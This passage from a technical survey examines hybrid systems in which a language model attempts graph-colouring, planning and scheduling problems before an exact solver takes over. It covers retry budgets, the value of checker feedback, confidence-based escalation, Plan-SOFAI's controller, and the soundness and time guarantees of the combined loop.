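| Same question, up to 15 tries | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
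| Same question, up to 25 tries | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Self-checking worsened results in three of the four domains. In a separate test as a judge, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often citing edges that were not in the graph. A loop with such a judge discards correct answers and keeps running until time runs out. In Blocksworld, where GPT-4 was a better judge, self-checking helped a little but still did worse than every method with a sound checker.

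For graph colouring, the content of the feedback made no visible difference. Plain re-asking matched the best feedback after 15 tries and scored slightly higher after 25. With 100 problems, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the differences among scores from 34% to 44% are not strong evidence that one method is better. Re-asking also sends less text per try, because its prompt stays the same length, while a loop that keeps its history sends more each round. Voting for the most common answer gained almost nothing, so the checker was responsible for most of the improvement.

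Blocksworld is the exception, because naming the first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 60% for "wrong" alone and 72% for 25 fresh tries. Those gaps are too large to be noise, although Stechly and colleagues write that the three kinds of feedback differed very little. An earlier paper by some of the same people, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), also found that detailed feedback helped. GPT-4 solved 74% of Blocksworld problems with pass/fail feedback and 86% when VAL named either the first error or every error. That test had only 50 problems, so the gap was six plans.

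Feedback may help more in planning than in graph colouring because VAL can identify the step that fails and the condition it lacks, and the model may need only to insert an action before that step. In a colouring, changing a vertex's colour to fix one clash can create another with a different neighbour. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure as Blocksworld, yet detailed feedback did not help there, so the model must also be able to interpret the message.

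In the SOFAI-LM experiments, multi-line feedback did better than single-line feedback on graph colouring. This need not contradict Stechly and colleagues, because both formats list the same clashes. The result shows that a small model can be sensitive to how an error list is laid out. It leaves open whether the model needs the list, since the experiments did not include pass/fail feedback or plain re-asking. They also used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the likeliest next word and so gives the same answer to the same prompt. Plain re-asking cannot help under that setting, so a fair test would have to let the model vary its answers.

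Gundawar and colleagues offer better evidence for detailed feedback. On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini did consistently worse when told only that its answer was wrong than when given a list of conflicts, though the first conflict alone worked about as well as the whole list. In the same experiments, however, simply asking for several solutions per round instead of one raised success after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%, with many more answers to check.

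They also tried a form of feedback that the model did not have to act on. When a critic rejected a hotel because its minimum stay was too long, a program deleted the hotel from all later prompts, so the model could not choose it again. On Travel Planner, this raised GPT-4o's score from 21.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 12.2% to 12.7%.

*GraphInstruct* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini three rounds to generate graphs with required properties. Pass/fail checking produced 75% of the total improvement over retries with no checker. Naming the type of rule broken, and then the exact rule with expected and observed values, each added only a little more. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that the level of detail in the feedback matters most.

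### Evidence from 2026

Newer experiments have used models both much smaller and much stronger than GPT-4. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) had three sizes of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder write short programs for 378 tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure. Some retries repeated only the original question. Others added the failed program with either the real test output or, as a placebo, a bare notice that the program was wrong.

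| Retry method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and bare notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |

The smallest model solved 56.6% with no retries. Retrying with test feedback raised this by 12 points, but the result was still 6 points below plain re-asking. The real test output was not measurably better than the placebo. Verma attributes the shortfall against plain re-asking to anchoring. A model shown its failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when it started afresh. The shortfall was largest for the models with the weakest first attempts and had nearly disappeared at 7 billion parameters.

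Verma also added solved examples from other tasks to the prompt, some chosen at random and some for their similarity. Neither kind helped or hurt. This is a reason to doubt that SOFAI-v2 gains much from retrieving past cases, although colouring and programming are different tasks and Verma's models were small.

If anchoring fades as first attempts improve, stronger models should benefit more from repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found roughly that pattern on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. With five attempts per problem, Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.9% of the problems with fresh tries and 76.8% with repair, while three stronger models did as well or better with repair. Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, the pieces of text providers bill by. However, the repair runs used greedy decoding and the fresh tries did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repair.

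A model can fix the fault that strong feedback describes and still give a wrong answer. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) gave models planning puzzles that involve images, and showed them pictures of how a plan had failed. The first revision fixed the pictured fault in 175 of 417 cases, compared with 70 for fresh attempts. But 132 of those 175 plans failed somewhere else, leaving 43 solved puzzles. Overall, picture feedback had a success rate of 39.6%, compared with 36.5% for five fresh attempts. When both methods had the same number of tokens, fresh attempts scored 40.6% and picture feedback 39.1%, a difference well within chance.

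Feedback does clearly beat independent tries in some settings. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recent models on seven benchmarks of programming, instruction following, medical questions and specialist reasoning. On the specialist reasoning benchmark, five independent tries solved at most about 14% of the 28 tasks compared, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% when it received a critique after each failure. Critiques led to far more repairs of failed requirements when the model writing them could see the grading criteria.

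Access to those criteria probably explains much of the difference from graph colouring. A colouring prompt already contains every edge, so a list of clashes gives the model no information it could not work out itself. A hidden test or a grading rubric contains information that is missing from the question and that fresh tries cannot supply. Feedback may also add information when the checker does a calculation that the model cannot easily do. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), plans had to come with a probabilistic guarantee, and feedback from the verifier beat independent restarts by about 14 points on randomly generated grids. On another group of test problems, restarts closed most of the gap.

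Models also differ in how well they use the same kind of feedback. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), feedback beat independent proposals at about equal token use for Qwen3.5, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2 but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with only three runs of each. Yen and colleagues saw some models resubmit a rejected answer unchanged, and others fix every fault listed in the feedback but break something that had passed. On the programming benchmark HumanEval Pro, the gap between the best and worst of four models was 10.8 points with five independent tries and 51.7 points when the five tries used details of the failed tests.

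A designer who picks the fast model by its unaided success rate can therefore pick badly. Yen and colleagues simulated this choice with ten trial tasks from HumanEval Pro. The model that did best over five independent tries solved 70.8% of new tasks in the feedback loop. Choosing by success within three rounds of feedback cost less, and the chosen model solved 96.8%.

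## Deciding when to call the exact solver

The best number of attempts to give the fast model before calling the exact solver depends on how long an attempt takes, how long the solver takes and how likely the next attempt is to succeed. Most published systems set this number by hand. When those three quantities are known, a short calculation gives the best number and shows what goes wrong with the simpler rules.

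### When another attempt pays

Suppose that one attempt, including the check, costs a, and that the exact solver costs s and always succeeds. The next attempt has probability p of passing the check. The controller can call the solver now, or allow one more attempt and call the solver only if that fails:

```
solver now:          s
one more attempt:    a + (1 − p) × s
```

The extra attempt saves time or money on average only if p × s is greater than a, which means p must exceed a/s. Both a and s must be in the same unit. If an attempt takes 3 seconds and the solver takes 60, the threshold is 5%. If the solver is quicker than a single attempt, the threshold is above 100% and the model should not run at all. This was true of the graphs of 5 and 10 vertices, which DSATUR coloured in about zero seconds.

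Now suppose that the model has a 40% chance per attempt on half of the problems and no chance on the other half, and that the controller cannot tell them apart. With the same 3 and 60 seconds, the figures are:

| Attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Problems still unsolved | Average time if the budget ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 51.0 s |
| 2 | 15% | 68% | 46.2 s |
| 3 | 10.6% | 60.8% | 43.9 s |
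| 4 | 7.1% | 56.5% | 43.2 s |
| 5 | 4.6% | 53.9% | 43.3 s |
| 6 | 2.9% | 52.3% | 44.0 s |
| 10 | 0.4% | 50.3% | 48.9 s |

The fifth attempt's chance of success is just below the threshold, so the best budget is four attempts. The average time is then about 43 seconds (9 for the model and 34 for the solver), compared with 60 seconds for the solver alone. Any budget from three to six attempts adds less than a second to the best average, but a budget of 18 would be slower than using the solver alone. If the solver took ten minutes instead of one, the threshold would drop to 0.5% and the best budget would rise to nine.

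The rule considers only the next attempt, which is enough if the chance of success never rises, but feedback can raise it. If the first attempt had a 2% chance and the second, after an error message, had 30%, the rule would call the solver immediately, even though allowing both attempts would take 47 seconds on average instead of 60. A designer who expects feedback to help should therefore compare the average time for different limits on the number of attempts, using a log of how many problems the model solved at each attempt.

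### Why failures are evidence of difficulty

In the example, the model's chance of solving a problem it is able to solve stays at 40% on every attempt. But the share of remaining problems it can solve falls from 50% at the start to 37.5% after one failure and about 11% after four. A controller that used the average first-try success rate of 20% for every attempt would never reach the 5% threshold, so it would never call the solver.

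Real problems vary in difficulty more smoothly than this, but the effect is the same. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) tested small language models on 128 mathematics problems. For any single problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over all the problems, this chance shrank much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because there was a long tail of problems that the models solved only very rarely. These make up most of the problems still unsolved after many attempts.

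If the share of unsolved problems falls in proportion to k^−α after k attempts, the next attempt succeeds with a probability of about α/k. That probability drops below a/s at about k = α × s/a, so the model should get roughly a fraction α of the solver's run time. For α = 0.3 and the values of s and a above, that means six attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) describes values of α below 1 as more common for language models. The formula is only approximate for small budgets, but it is a reasonable first guess when a designer has no better data.

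Stechly and colleagues sent GPT-4 the same graph-colouring questions repeatedly, and its score rose from 16% after one try to 40% after 15 and 44% after 25. Between the second try and the fifteenth, each try solved about 2.4% of the remaining problems, so another try was worthwhile only if the solver took longer than about 42 tries. After the fifteenth, the rate fell to about 0.7%, and that threshold rose to around 150 tries. These numbers are rough because there were only 100 problems, but a solver colours such small graphs almost instantly, much faster than either threshold.

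The same reasoning applies when many problems share a fixed total number of attempts. Meir and colleagues proved that it is better to try each problem once, then keep going round the ones the model has not solved. No other way of allocating independent attempts solves more problems on average, whatever the mix of difficulty. Finishing each problem before starting the next can use up every attempt on one very hard problem near the front of the queue. The proof also covers an unreliable checker, provided that its rates of false acceptance and false rejection add up to less than one. It does not cover attempts that use feedback, because they are not independent.

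The order in which the model and solver run matters when time may run out before the queue is empty. The model can go through the whole queue once or twice before the solver starts on the remaining problems.

### When the solver's time is unpredictable

Solvers rarely take a fixed 60 seconds. One problem may take a fraction of a second and another of the same size several hours. To minimize average time, the controller can use the solver's expected time as s, calculated over only the problems that reach the solver. If the problems the model fails on are also slow for the solver, each failure raises s and lowers the threshold, so the controller should allow the model more attempts than the simple calculation gives.

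The solver's average time can also be too little information to identify the best strategy. Suppose the solver takes 1 second on nine problems out of ten and 591 seconds on the tenth, which again averages 60. Asking the model first, for up to four attempts, still takes 43 seconds on average. It would be quicker to run the solver for one second, pause it if it has not finished, give the model up to nine attempts, and resume the solver if they all fail. If the model's chance of success does not depend on how long the solver takes, this averages about 33 seconds.

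Under a hard time limit, the goal is to finish before the limit rather than to save time. Each 3-second attempt by the model takes 3 seconds from the end of the solver's run. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is greater than the chance that the solver, if still running when those last 3 seconds begin, would finish during them. When the solver is very unlikely to finish, nearly any attempt is worth making, and stopping after a fixed five attempts wastes the remaining time.

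With spare processors, the controller can start both at once and take the first valid answer, as a portfolio does. In the original example, this cuts the average wait from 43 seconds to 34. The solver does about as much work as before, because it stops as soon as the model succeeds, but the model runs for 34 seconds per problem instead of 9. Since an attempt no longer delays the solver, it is worthwhile if the price of the model call is less than the value of the waiting time it is likely to save.

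### Fixed budgets and stalled scores

A fixed budget is the simplest rule, and the example suggests that setting it slightly wrong does little harm. Using the same budget for problems whose solving times differ enormously does more harm. Khandelwal and colleagues allowed five rounds on every graph, which is too many for the smallest graphs. But without a time limit, DSATUR took about 20,000 seconds on average on 50-vertex graphs, so even a 10-second attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success would have been worth making.

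*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* compares budgets of 5, 10 and 15 rounds. More rounds always solved more problems, but the first five gave the largest gain, as one would expect if the easier problems are solved first.

*The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) proposes setting the budget from data on program repair. It fits an exponential curve to the falling effectiveness of successive repair attempts, then finds the attempt by which effectiveness has dropped by a chosen percentage. If the decay rate is 0.5 per attempt and the chosen drop is 80%, this is ln(5)/0.5, or 3.2, which rounds up to four. The paper uses this point to restart from the original problem statement, not to call another solver. As a rule for calling the exact solver, it would not account for how long the solver takes. In the worked example, the right time to call the solver was when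 the chance of success had fallen by about three quarters, but with a ten-minute solver it would be after a fall of 97.5%.

A stall rule calls the solver when the score stops improving. SOFAI-v2 and SOFAI-LM both combine a stall rule with a fixed budget. In SOFAI-v2's experiments, the solver takes over after five rounds without improvement, but the budget is also five rounds, so the rule never triggers before the budget runs out.

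The stricter version, which requires every score to beat the one before, can stop too soon. If the model's attempts are independent, the second score has at most an even chance of beating the first, because the two answers could equally well have come in the opposite order, and a tie counts as a stall. At least half of the runs with two failed attempts would end there, even on problems that the model could solve with a few more tries. The score may also be a poor measure of how close the model is to a solution. A colouring with one bad edge can be harder to fix than one with three, if fixing that edge means recolouring half of the graph.

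An exact repeat of a rejected answer is a better sign that the model is stuck, and a controller can detect the repeat by comparing the answers as text.

For tasks whose valid answers vary in quality, such as schedules of different lengths, *BEACON* (2025) treats each new answer as a draw from an unknown distribution. It keeps sampling only while the expected improvement outweighs the resources needed for another sample. It stops early if each sample uses a lot of resources or the best answer so far is far above average, and continues longer if the answers vary a great deal.

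### Confidence thresholds

A controller without a reliable checker needs another way to estimate whether an answer is right. It usually uses a confidence score, such as the average probability the model gave to the words it wrote, or the share of several answers that agree. The controller accepts the answer if the score is above a threshold.

*Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) derives the best threshold for a small model backed by a larger one. Accepting an answer with confidence P carries an error risk of 1 − P. Passing the question on carries the larger model's error rate r, plus a charge for its extra cost c, multiplied by a weight λ for how much cost matters. The controller should therefore accept when:

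```
P ≥ 1 − r − λ × c
```

An exact solver has an error rate of zero, apart from bugs and mistakes in the formal specification. The threshold is then 1 − λc, and saving a solver run is the only reason to accept an unchecked answer. At a threshold of 95%, the user would accept one wrong answer to avoid 20 solver runs.

This works only if the confidence score is calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time. The paper proves that poor calibration increases the loss by at most the average calibration error, so scores that are off by ten percentage points on average add no more than 0.1.

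*Conformal Cascade* (2026) is more pessimistic about such thresholds, because no formula links a threshold on a raw score to the error rate that users will see. That rate depends on how questions, scores and correct answers are related. The paper replaces the score with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a set of test questions to build, for each new question, a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The size of that set determines whether the question goes to a larger model. The user chooses the acceptable error rate, which determines the threshold.

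Some systems try several models in sequence before calling the exact solver. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) shows that in the best such chain, the expected gain in accuracy per unit of later cost is the same at every point where a question can move on. If the gain were higher at one point, sending a few more questions onward there and fewer elsewhere would raise accuracy at no extra cost. In tests on five benchmarks with a pool of eight models, two-model chains beat the best single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. When given simulated confidence scores that were very good at detecting the current model's mistakes, longer chains helped on four of the five benchmarks. A score is less useful if it mostly detects questions that every model gets wrong, because passing those to another model gains nothing. A complete solver at the end of the chain reduces this problem.

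An unreliable checker creates a further difficulty if the loop repairs one answer repeatedly, because a correct answer can fail the check and then get worse. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, model this with four numbers: the checker's rates of false acceptance and false rejection, the probability α that a repair fixes a wrong answer, and the probability β that it breaks a right one. (This α is unrelated to the one for repeated attempts.) If b is the probability that the current answer is right, one more repair changes that probability by:

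```
(1 − b) × α − b × β
```

Another repair raises the chance of a right answer only while b, the probability that the current answer is right, is below α/(α + β), where α is the share of wrong answers that a repair fixes and β is the share of right answers that it breaks. For example, if repairs fix 30% of wrong answers and break 10% of right ones, the loop should stop once b reaches 75%. Suppose half of the first answers are right, and the checker accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If three independent checks all accept an answer, b rises to 92% and the loop should stop. If only two of the three accept it, b is 46% and another repair is worthwhile.

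Wu and colleagues found repairs that broke correct answers about 94% of the time. In a stress test on school mathematics problems, their stopping rule left 60.6 percentage points more answers correct than a fixed five rounds of repair, using an average of 0.72 rounds. Their loop has no exact solver, so it returns the current answer when it stops. A system with one could send the uncertain cases to the solver instead. These results don't apply with a sound checker, which ends the run at the first correct answer, so extra rounds can at worst waste time.

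### Plan-SOFAI's two-stage controller

*Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) presents Plan-SOFAI, a planning system that combines several of these ideas in one controller. Its exact solver for ordinary planning is Fast Downward. Its fast part can either use Plansformer, a language model for code that the researchers fine-tuned on planning problems, or reuse the plan from the most similar problem in its memory. Plansformer writes a valid plan about 90% of the time, and its confidence is the average probability of the tokens in the plan.

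Unlike the basic loop, Plan-SOFAI gives the fast part only one attempt. It then makes a quick decision based mainly on confidence. If that does not settle the matter, it compares the expected benefit of the solver with its expected cost. With the default settings, the procedure is roughly this:

```
plan, confidence = fast_part(problem)
record = average share of goals reached by past fast plans
         (1 if there are fewer than 20 of them)

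# Stage 1
if memory holds at least 20 solved problems
   and confidence × record ≥ 0.6:
       use the plan if it reaches half the goals, else call the solver

# Stage 2
cost = expected solver time / time left
if cost > 1, or by chance (4% of the time):
       use the plan if it reaches half the goals, else call the solver
if the plan reaches fewer than half the goals:
       call the solver
if 1 − 0.4 × cost > share of goals reached × record:
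       call the solver
otherwise use the plan
```

The controller estimates solver time from past problems of similar difficulty, judging difficulty by features such as the number of possible actions. The 4% of random choices give the fast part a chance to build up a record when its confidence is low. If the solver runs out of time, the system can still return the fast plan, provided it was good enough.

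Suppose a plan reaches three of four goals, its confidence is 0.6 and the record is 0.9. The product of confidence and record is 0.54, so the decision passes to stage 2, where the plan's value is 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. With 58 seconds left and an expected solver time of 30 seconds, the left side of the last test is 0.79. This is above 0.675, so the controller calls the solver. If the expected solver time is 50 seconds instead, the left side falls to 0.66 and the controller returns the incomplete plan.

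Oddly, the last test can lead the controller to call the solver even when the checker has found that the plan reaches every goal. The controller still lowers the plan's value based on the record of earlier plans. If that record is 0.9, a plan that reaches every goal has a value of 0.9, so the controller calls the solver whenever it expects an answer within a quarter of the remaining time. Fast Downward may find a shorter plan, but the controller's formula does not include plan length.

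The researchers tested the system on 700 Blocksworld problems with 4 to 13 blocks and a limit of 60 seconds each. They counted a problem as solved if the plan reached about half of its goals, and counted each unsolved problem as taking the full 60 seconds.

| System | Solved | Average time | Average share of goals reached | Fast plans used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward alone | 586 | 12.3 s | 0.84 | 0 |
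| With reuse of the most similar plan | 593 | 11.6 s | 0.79 | 151 |
| With Plansformer | 671 | 18.7 s | 0.89 | 626 |
| With both | 671 | 18.5 s | 0.90 | 624 |
| With a random past plan | 587 | 12.2 s | 0.80 | 68 |

The version with both fast parts solved 671 problems, 14.5% more than Fast Downward's 586, although the paper's table gives the increase as 19%. It also took about 50% longer on average, despite the paper's statement that it had the lowest average solving time. Fast Downward was faster on small problems but slowed sharply on large ones, where Plansformer's time stayed nearly constant. Some of the 671 plans were only partial, while all of Fast Downward's 586 reached every goal. These figures therefore don't show how much the language model helps a user who needs a complete plan.

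The second test used 240 problems in which agents must reason about what other agents know, with a limit of 90 seconds. These problems were too long for Plansformer's input, so the fast part only reused past plans. The specialist planner EFP 2.0 alone solved 149 in 42.7 seconds on average, and the best combination solved 222 in 14.5 seconds. Choosing past plans at random achieved nearly half of that gain, with 181 solved, probably in large part because the system accepted half-finished plans. Combining both similarity measures did worse than using either alone, with 197 solved. Fabiano and colleagues attribute this to heavier use of the fast part, so the solver added fewer new plans to the memory.

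The later version in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* can set the required share of goals to 1, in which case the controller skips the comparison in stage 2. If the plan fails the check, the controller calls the solver if it estimates that the solver has enough time. This is close to the basic loop with a budget of one. When a sound checker can test whether a plan is correct, a confidence score adds little once the plan exists. It would be more useful before the next attempt, as an estimate of p.

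### The grid experiment

*Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed SOFAI study of a controller that changes with experience, though the study uses neither a language model nor an exact solver. In the experiment, an agent crosses a grid from a start cell to a goal whose position it does not know. It loses 4 points for each step and 50 for breaking a constraint, such as by entering a forbidden cell or making a forbidden type of move, and it earns 10 for reaching the goal. It does not know the constraints in advance, and 10% of its moves can take it to the wrong cell.

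The fast part is a simple reinforcement learner, which looks up the rewards of past moves and picks the move with the highest expected total reward. The researchers built five versions that make between 0% and 100% of their moves at random. The slow part is a model of human decision-making that repeatedly compares a safe route with a short one before choosing a move. It usually does better than the fast part, but without any guarantee.

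At every step, the controller chooses between the learner and the slow part. It considers the slow part if the current path is going worse than usual, or if its trust in the learner is no higher than a setting called risk aversion. Trust is the lower of the learner's confidence and the share of its past moves that broke no constraint. The controller then calls the slow part if the expected gain in reward is at least the slow part's expected time divided by the time remaining. This is similar to the rule that compares p with a/s, but it uses reward instead of success.

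After every 25 paths, the controller also recomputes a sample of recent ones with the slow part alone, starting from the first step the learner chose. If the new paths are better, it lowers the threshold for calling the slow part.

The table gives the average reward and computing time per path, over ten random grids with 500 paths each. Higher rewards are better, so −121 is better than −208. The slow part alone averaged a reward of −208 and took 236 milliseconds per path.

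| Random moves by the learner | Learner alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −3,245 in 0.3 ms | −213 in 207 ms |
| 75% | −1,280 in 1.5 ms | −179 in 148 ms |
| 50% | −721 in 1.6 ms | −146 in 110 ms |
| 25% | −453 in 1.3 ms | −121 in 70 ms |
| 0% | −622 in 26 ms | −156 in 100 ms |

The combination was faster than the slow part alone in all five versions and had a better reward in four. However, with no random moves, its paths averaged 16.3 steps, compared with 11.5 for the slow part alone. The standard deviations are also larger than most of the averages.

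The supplementary runs are less favourable to the combination. The researchers repeated the experiment on a newer computer to test different controller settings. With four forbidden types of move, as in the main experiment, the slow part alone scored −158. Every version of the combination was faster but did worse, scoring −196 at best. Recomputing past paths improved the reward in 23 of 30 comparisons and took more time in all 30, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across all measures. Together, the main and supplementary runs are stronger evidence that the combination saves time than that it improves quality.

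When the learner never moved at random, the controller alternated between it and the slow part at first, then mostly used the learner after about 150 paths. With 25% random moves, it mostly used the learner almost from the start. With a fully random learner, it kept relying on the slow part, and did so even more after about 250 paths. The learner improves because the record of past moves, including the slow part's good ones, keeps growing. In an earlier version, described in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini and colleagues, 2022), the learner overtook the slow part after about 450 paths. That controller used the learner in a cell only after about 200 earlier decisions there, so the timing of the shift depends partly on the settings. If a language model improves through stored examples or further training, p changes over time and the attempt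 budget should change with it.

Raising risk aversion had the intended effect. With 25% random moves, going from the lowest setting to the highest increased the slow part's share of moves from 22% to 34%, cut broken constraints from 1.75 to 0.94 per path, and raised the reward from −201 to −121. The main table also reports a reward of −121, so the main comparison appears to have used the highest setting. At the lowest setting, the combination scored about the same as the slow part alone.

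## Handing the problem to the exact solver

When the fast model in SOFAI-v2 has used up its tries, the controller gives DSATUR only the graph and the number of colours, and discards the failed colourings and error messages. This makes the system easy to reason about, because the solver behaves just as it would have without the model. It also throws away work that took time, and several research groups have tried to use such work.

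### DSATUR on the five-vertex graph

DSATUR picks the uncoloured vertex with the highest saturation, the number of different colours its neighbours already have, and breaks ties by choosing the vertex with the most edges. It gives that vertex the lowest-numbered colour that none of its neighbours has. If no colour is left, the solver undoes its latest choice and tries the next colour there. The traditional algorithm instead adds a new colour when no existing one is available. Khandelwal and colleagues fixed the number of colours in advance, so the algorithm tests whether a colouring with that many colours exists.

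The example graph has the edges AB, AC, BC, CD and DE, and the limit is two colours. The run below breaks ties in alphabetical order.

| Step | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every saturation is 0, and C has the most edges (three) | C gets colour 1 |
| 2 | A, B and D all have saturation 1 and two edges | A gets colour 2 |
| 3 | B has saturation 2, because it touches A and C | No colour is left for B. A has no alternative either, so the solver goes back to C |
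| 4 | C has one untried colour | C gets colour 2 |
| 5 | A, B and D tie again | A gets colour 1 |
| 6 | B touches both colours again | No colour is left for B, A or C, so no colouring exists |

These steps prove the result because they cover every case. The 32 possible assignments fall into four groups of eight, according to the colours of A and C. In two of the groups, A and C have the same colour, which isn't allowed because they share an edge. In the other two, B has no colour left. The colours of D and E make no difference, and the solver never assigns them. Unlike a SAT solver that logs a proof, DSATUR keeps no record of this argument, so readers have to trust the code or check the answer with another solver.

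Steps 4 to 6 repeat steps 1 to 3 with the colours swapped. A solver can avoid the repetition by letting each vertex take only a colour already in use or one new colour, since unused colours are interchangeable. The saving is tiny here but enormous on larger graphs. A dead end occurs only when a vertex has neighbours of all k colours, so on an unsolvable graph the plain search meets each dead end k! times, once for each permutation of the colours, or 362,880 times with nine colours. Khandelwal and colleagues do not mention this shortcut when describing their solver. If their code lacks it too, the 20,000 seconds that DSATUR averaged on 50-vertex graphs are a poor guide to how fast an exact solver can be.

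### What the combined system guarantees

If the checker is sound, the solver is sound and complete, and only the solver may declare a problem unsolvable, then the basic loop is sound and complete. If the model gets at most *B* attempts, each attempt and its check take *a* seconds in total, and the solver takes *s* seconds on the problem, the user gets an answer within *B* × *a* + *s* seconds.

The guarantee and the bound don't depend on the language model. Both would still hold if a program that printed random colourings replaced it, though the average time would be worse. When a problem has many valid answers, the model also affects which one the user receives. This matters if the user wants the shortest plan or the fewest colours, because the loop stops at the first valid answer without running the solver to find a better one.

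The wasted attempts slow down small problems proportionally far more than large ones. In SOFAI-v2, each attempt by Mistral-7B took three to four seconds, so five failures make a run on a five-vertex graph roughly 16,000 times longer but add only about 0.1% to a solver run of 20,000 seconds.

The checker and the solver must also work from the same formal specification. For example, if the checker for an exam timetable requires the mathematics exam to be in the first slot but the solver's input omits this rule, the solver may return a timetable that the checker would reject. If the system checks the solver's answers, it rejects the timetable and has no other method to try. Otherwise, it returns a wrong timetable. If only the solver's input contains the rule, the solver may report that no timetable exists when one does. Planning systems can avoid both faults fairly easily because the planner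 and the validator VAL can read the same PDDL files.

A time limit weakens the guarantee. A run that reaches the limit has to end with "unknown", because failing to find a colouring in time does not show that none exists. The model's attempts also reduce the time left for the solver. With a limit of L seconds, the solver alone answers every problem it can finish in L, while the combined system is guaranteed to answer only those it can finish in L − B × a. Under SOFAI-v2's limit of 200 seconds, five attempts can leave DSATUR with about 180. If DSATUR needs 190 seconds for a graph that the model cannot colour, the combined system fails on a problem that DSATUR alone would have solved. Running the solver on a separate processor from the start avoids this loss, as does giving it the full limit after the model has finished.

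### Starting a planner from the model's plan

A planner that works by local search can start from the model's plan. LPG, one of the planners in the SOFAI systems, takes a seed plan and repeatedly repairs its flaws until the plan works. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested this in the Blocksworld, Logistics and Mystery Blocksworld domains, comparing the model's plan as a seed with an empty plan and a random plan as long as the model's. The table gives the average number of search steps.

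| Problems and model | Empty plan | Random plan | Model's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, GPT-4 | 15.8 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Blocksworld, Instruct-GPT3 | 15.8 | 20.1 | 14.5 |
| Logistics, GPT-4 | 77.5 | 144.4 | 51.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 16.1 |

GPT-4's plans cut the search by 44% in Blocksworld and by 34% in Logistics. They made no difference in Mystery Blocksworld, where the misleading names also ruined GPT-4's unaided planning. Starting from a bad plan can be worse than starting from none, as happened with the random plans. LPG's final plans were valid whatever it started from, but they were longer when it started from GPT-4's plan, with 10.8 actions instead of 8.5 in Blocksworld and 32.2 instead of 23.7 in Logistics.

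These figures overstate how much a failed plan shortens the search, because the seeds included plans that were already correct. GPT-4 had solved 206 of the 600 Blocksworld problems under the same kind of prompt. If LPG needed no steps for those, it averaged about 13.5 steps on the other 394, only 14% below the average for an empty plan. The same estimate for Logistics gives about 61 steps, or about 22% below. The true gain may be somewhat larger, since the problems GPT-4 failed on were probably harder than average. In the basic loop the seed takes no extra work, as the model has already written it, but the savings are small and the searches were already short.

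### Warm starts in integer programming

Solving an integer program means finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities and make some total as small or as large as possible. Solvers commonly use branch and bound. They split the problem into smaller ones, calculate a limit on how good each one's solutions could be, and discard any whose limit is no better than the best solution found so far. Starting with a good solution lets the solver discard more of these smaller problems.

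Suppose the model writes a valid exam timetable with 12 slots and the user wants as few slots as possible. The solver can then ignore every branch that needs 12 or more and search only for a timetable with 11 or fewer.

Gurobi, a commercial solver for such problems, accepts warm starts of this kind. According to its *Warm Start Options*, it accepts a valid start immediately, tries to repair an invalid one, and discards it if the repair fails. The user can also supply values for only some of the variables. According to a Gurobi support article, the solver can reject a start because its own quick methods have already found an equally good solution.

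The most useful warm start is therefore an answer that passed the checker but may not be optimal. A rejected answer gives branch and bound nothing to compare with unless the repair succeeds. When the question is only whether a solution exists, a successful repair answers it, leaving no search to speed up.

Even a good guess about the values doesn't help the solver when a problem has no solution. A designer could make DSATUR try the model's colour first at each vertex. This would change only the order of the search, so the solver would stay complete and might reach a solution sooner. But if there is no solution, it must rule out every case, whatever the order. In the two-colour example, it would make the same four assignments for any colouring the model proposed.

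Local search can make more use of wrong answers. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) used model outputs as starting points for Feasibility Jump, a local search method for integer programs, on solvable problems only and with a 30-second limit. The best starting points came from a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, taking the best of eight outputs. From these, Feasibility Jump succeeded on 98.56% of the problems, in 0.96 seconds on average. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode gave a valid solution outright more often, on 31.2% of the problems, but its outputs led to weaker results after the search. A designer who plans to reuse failed attempts therefore needs to measure how close a model's wrong answers come to a valid solution, which is a different property from how often the model is right.

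Local search is incomplete, so a system that hands its failures only to LPG or Feasibility Jump loses completeness. It can regain it by also running an exact solver on the problem alone.

### Using failed programs to steer a search

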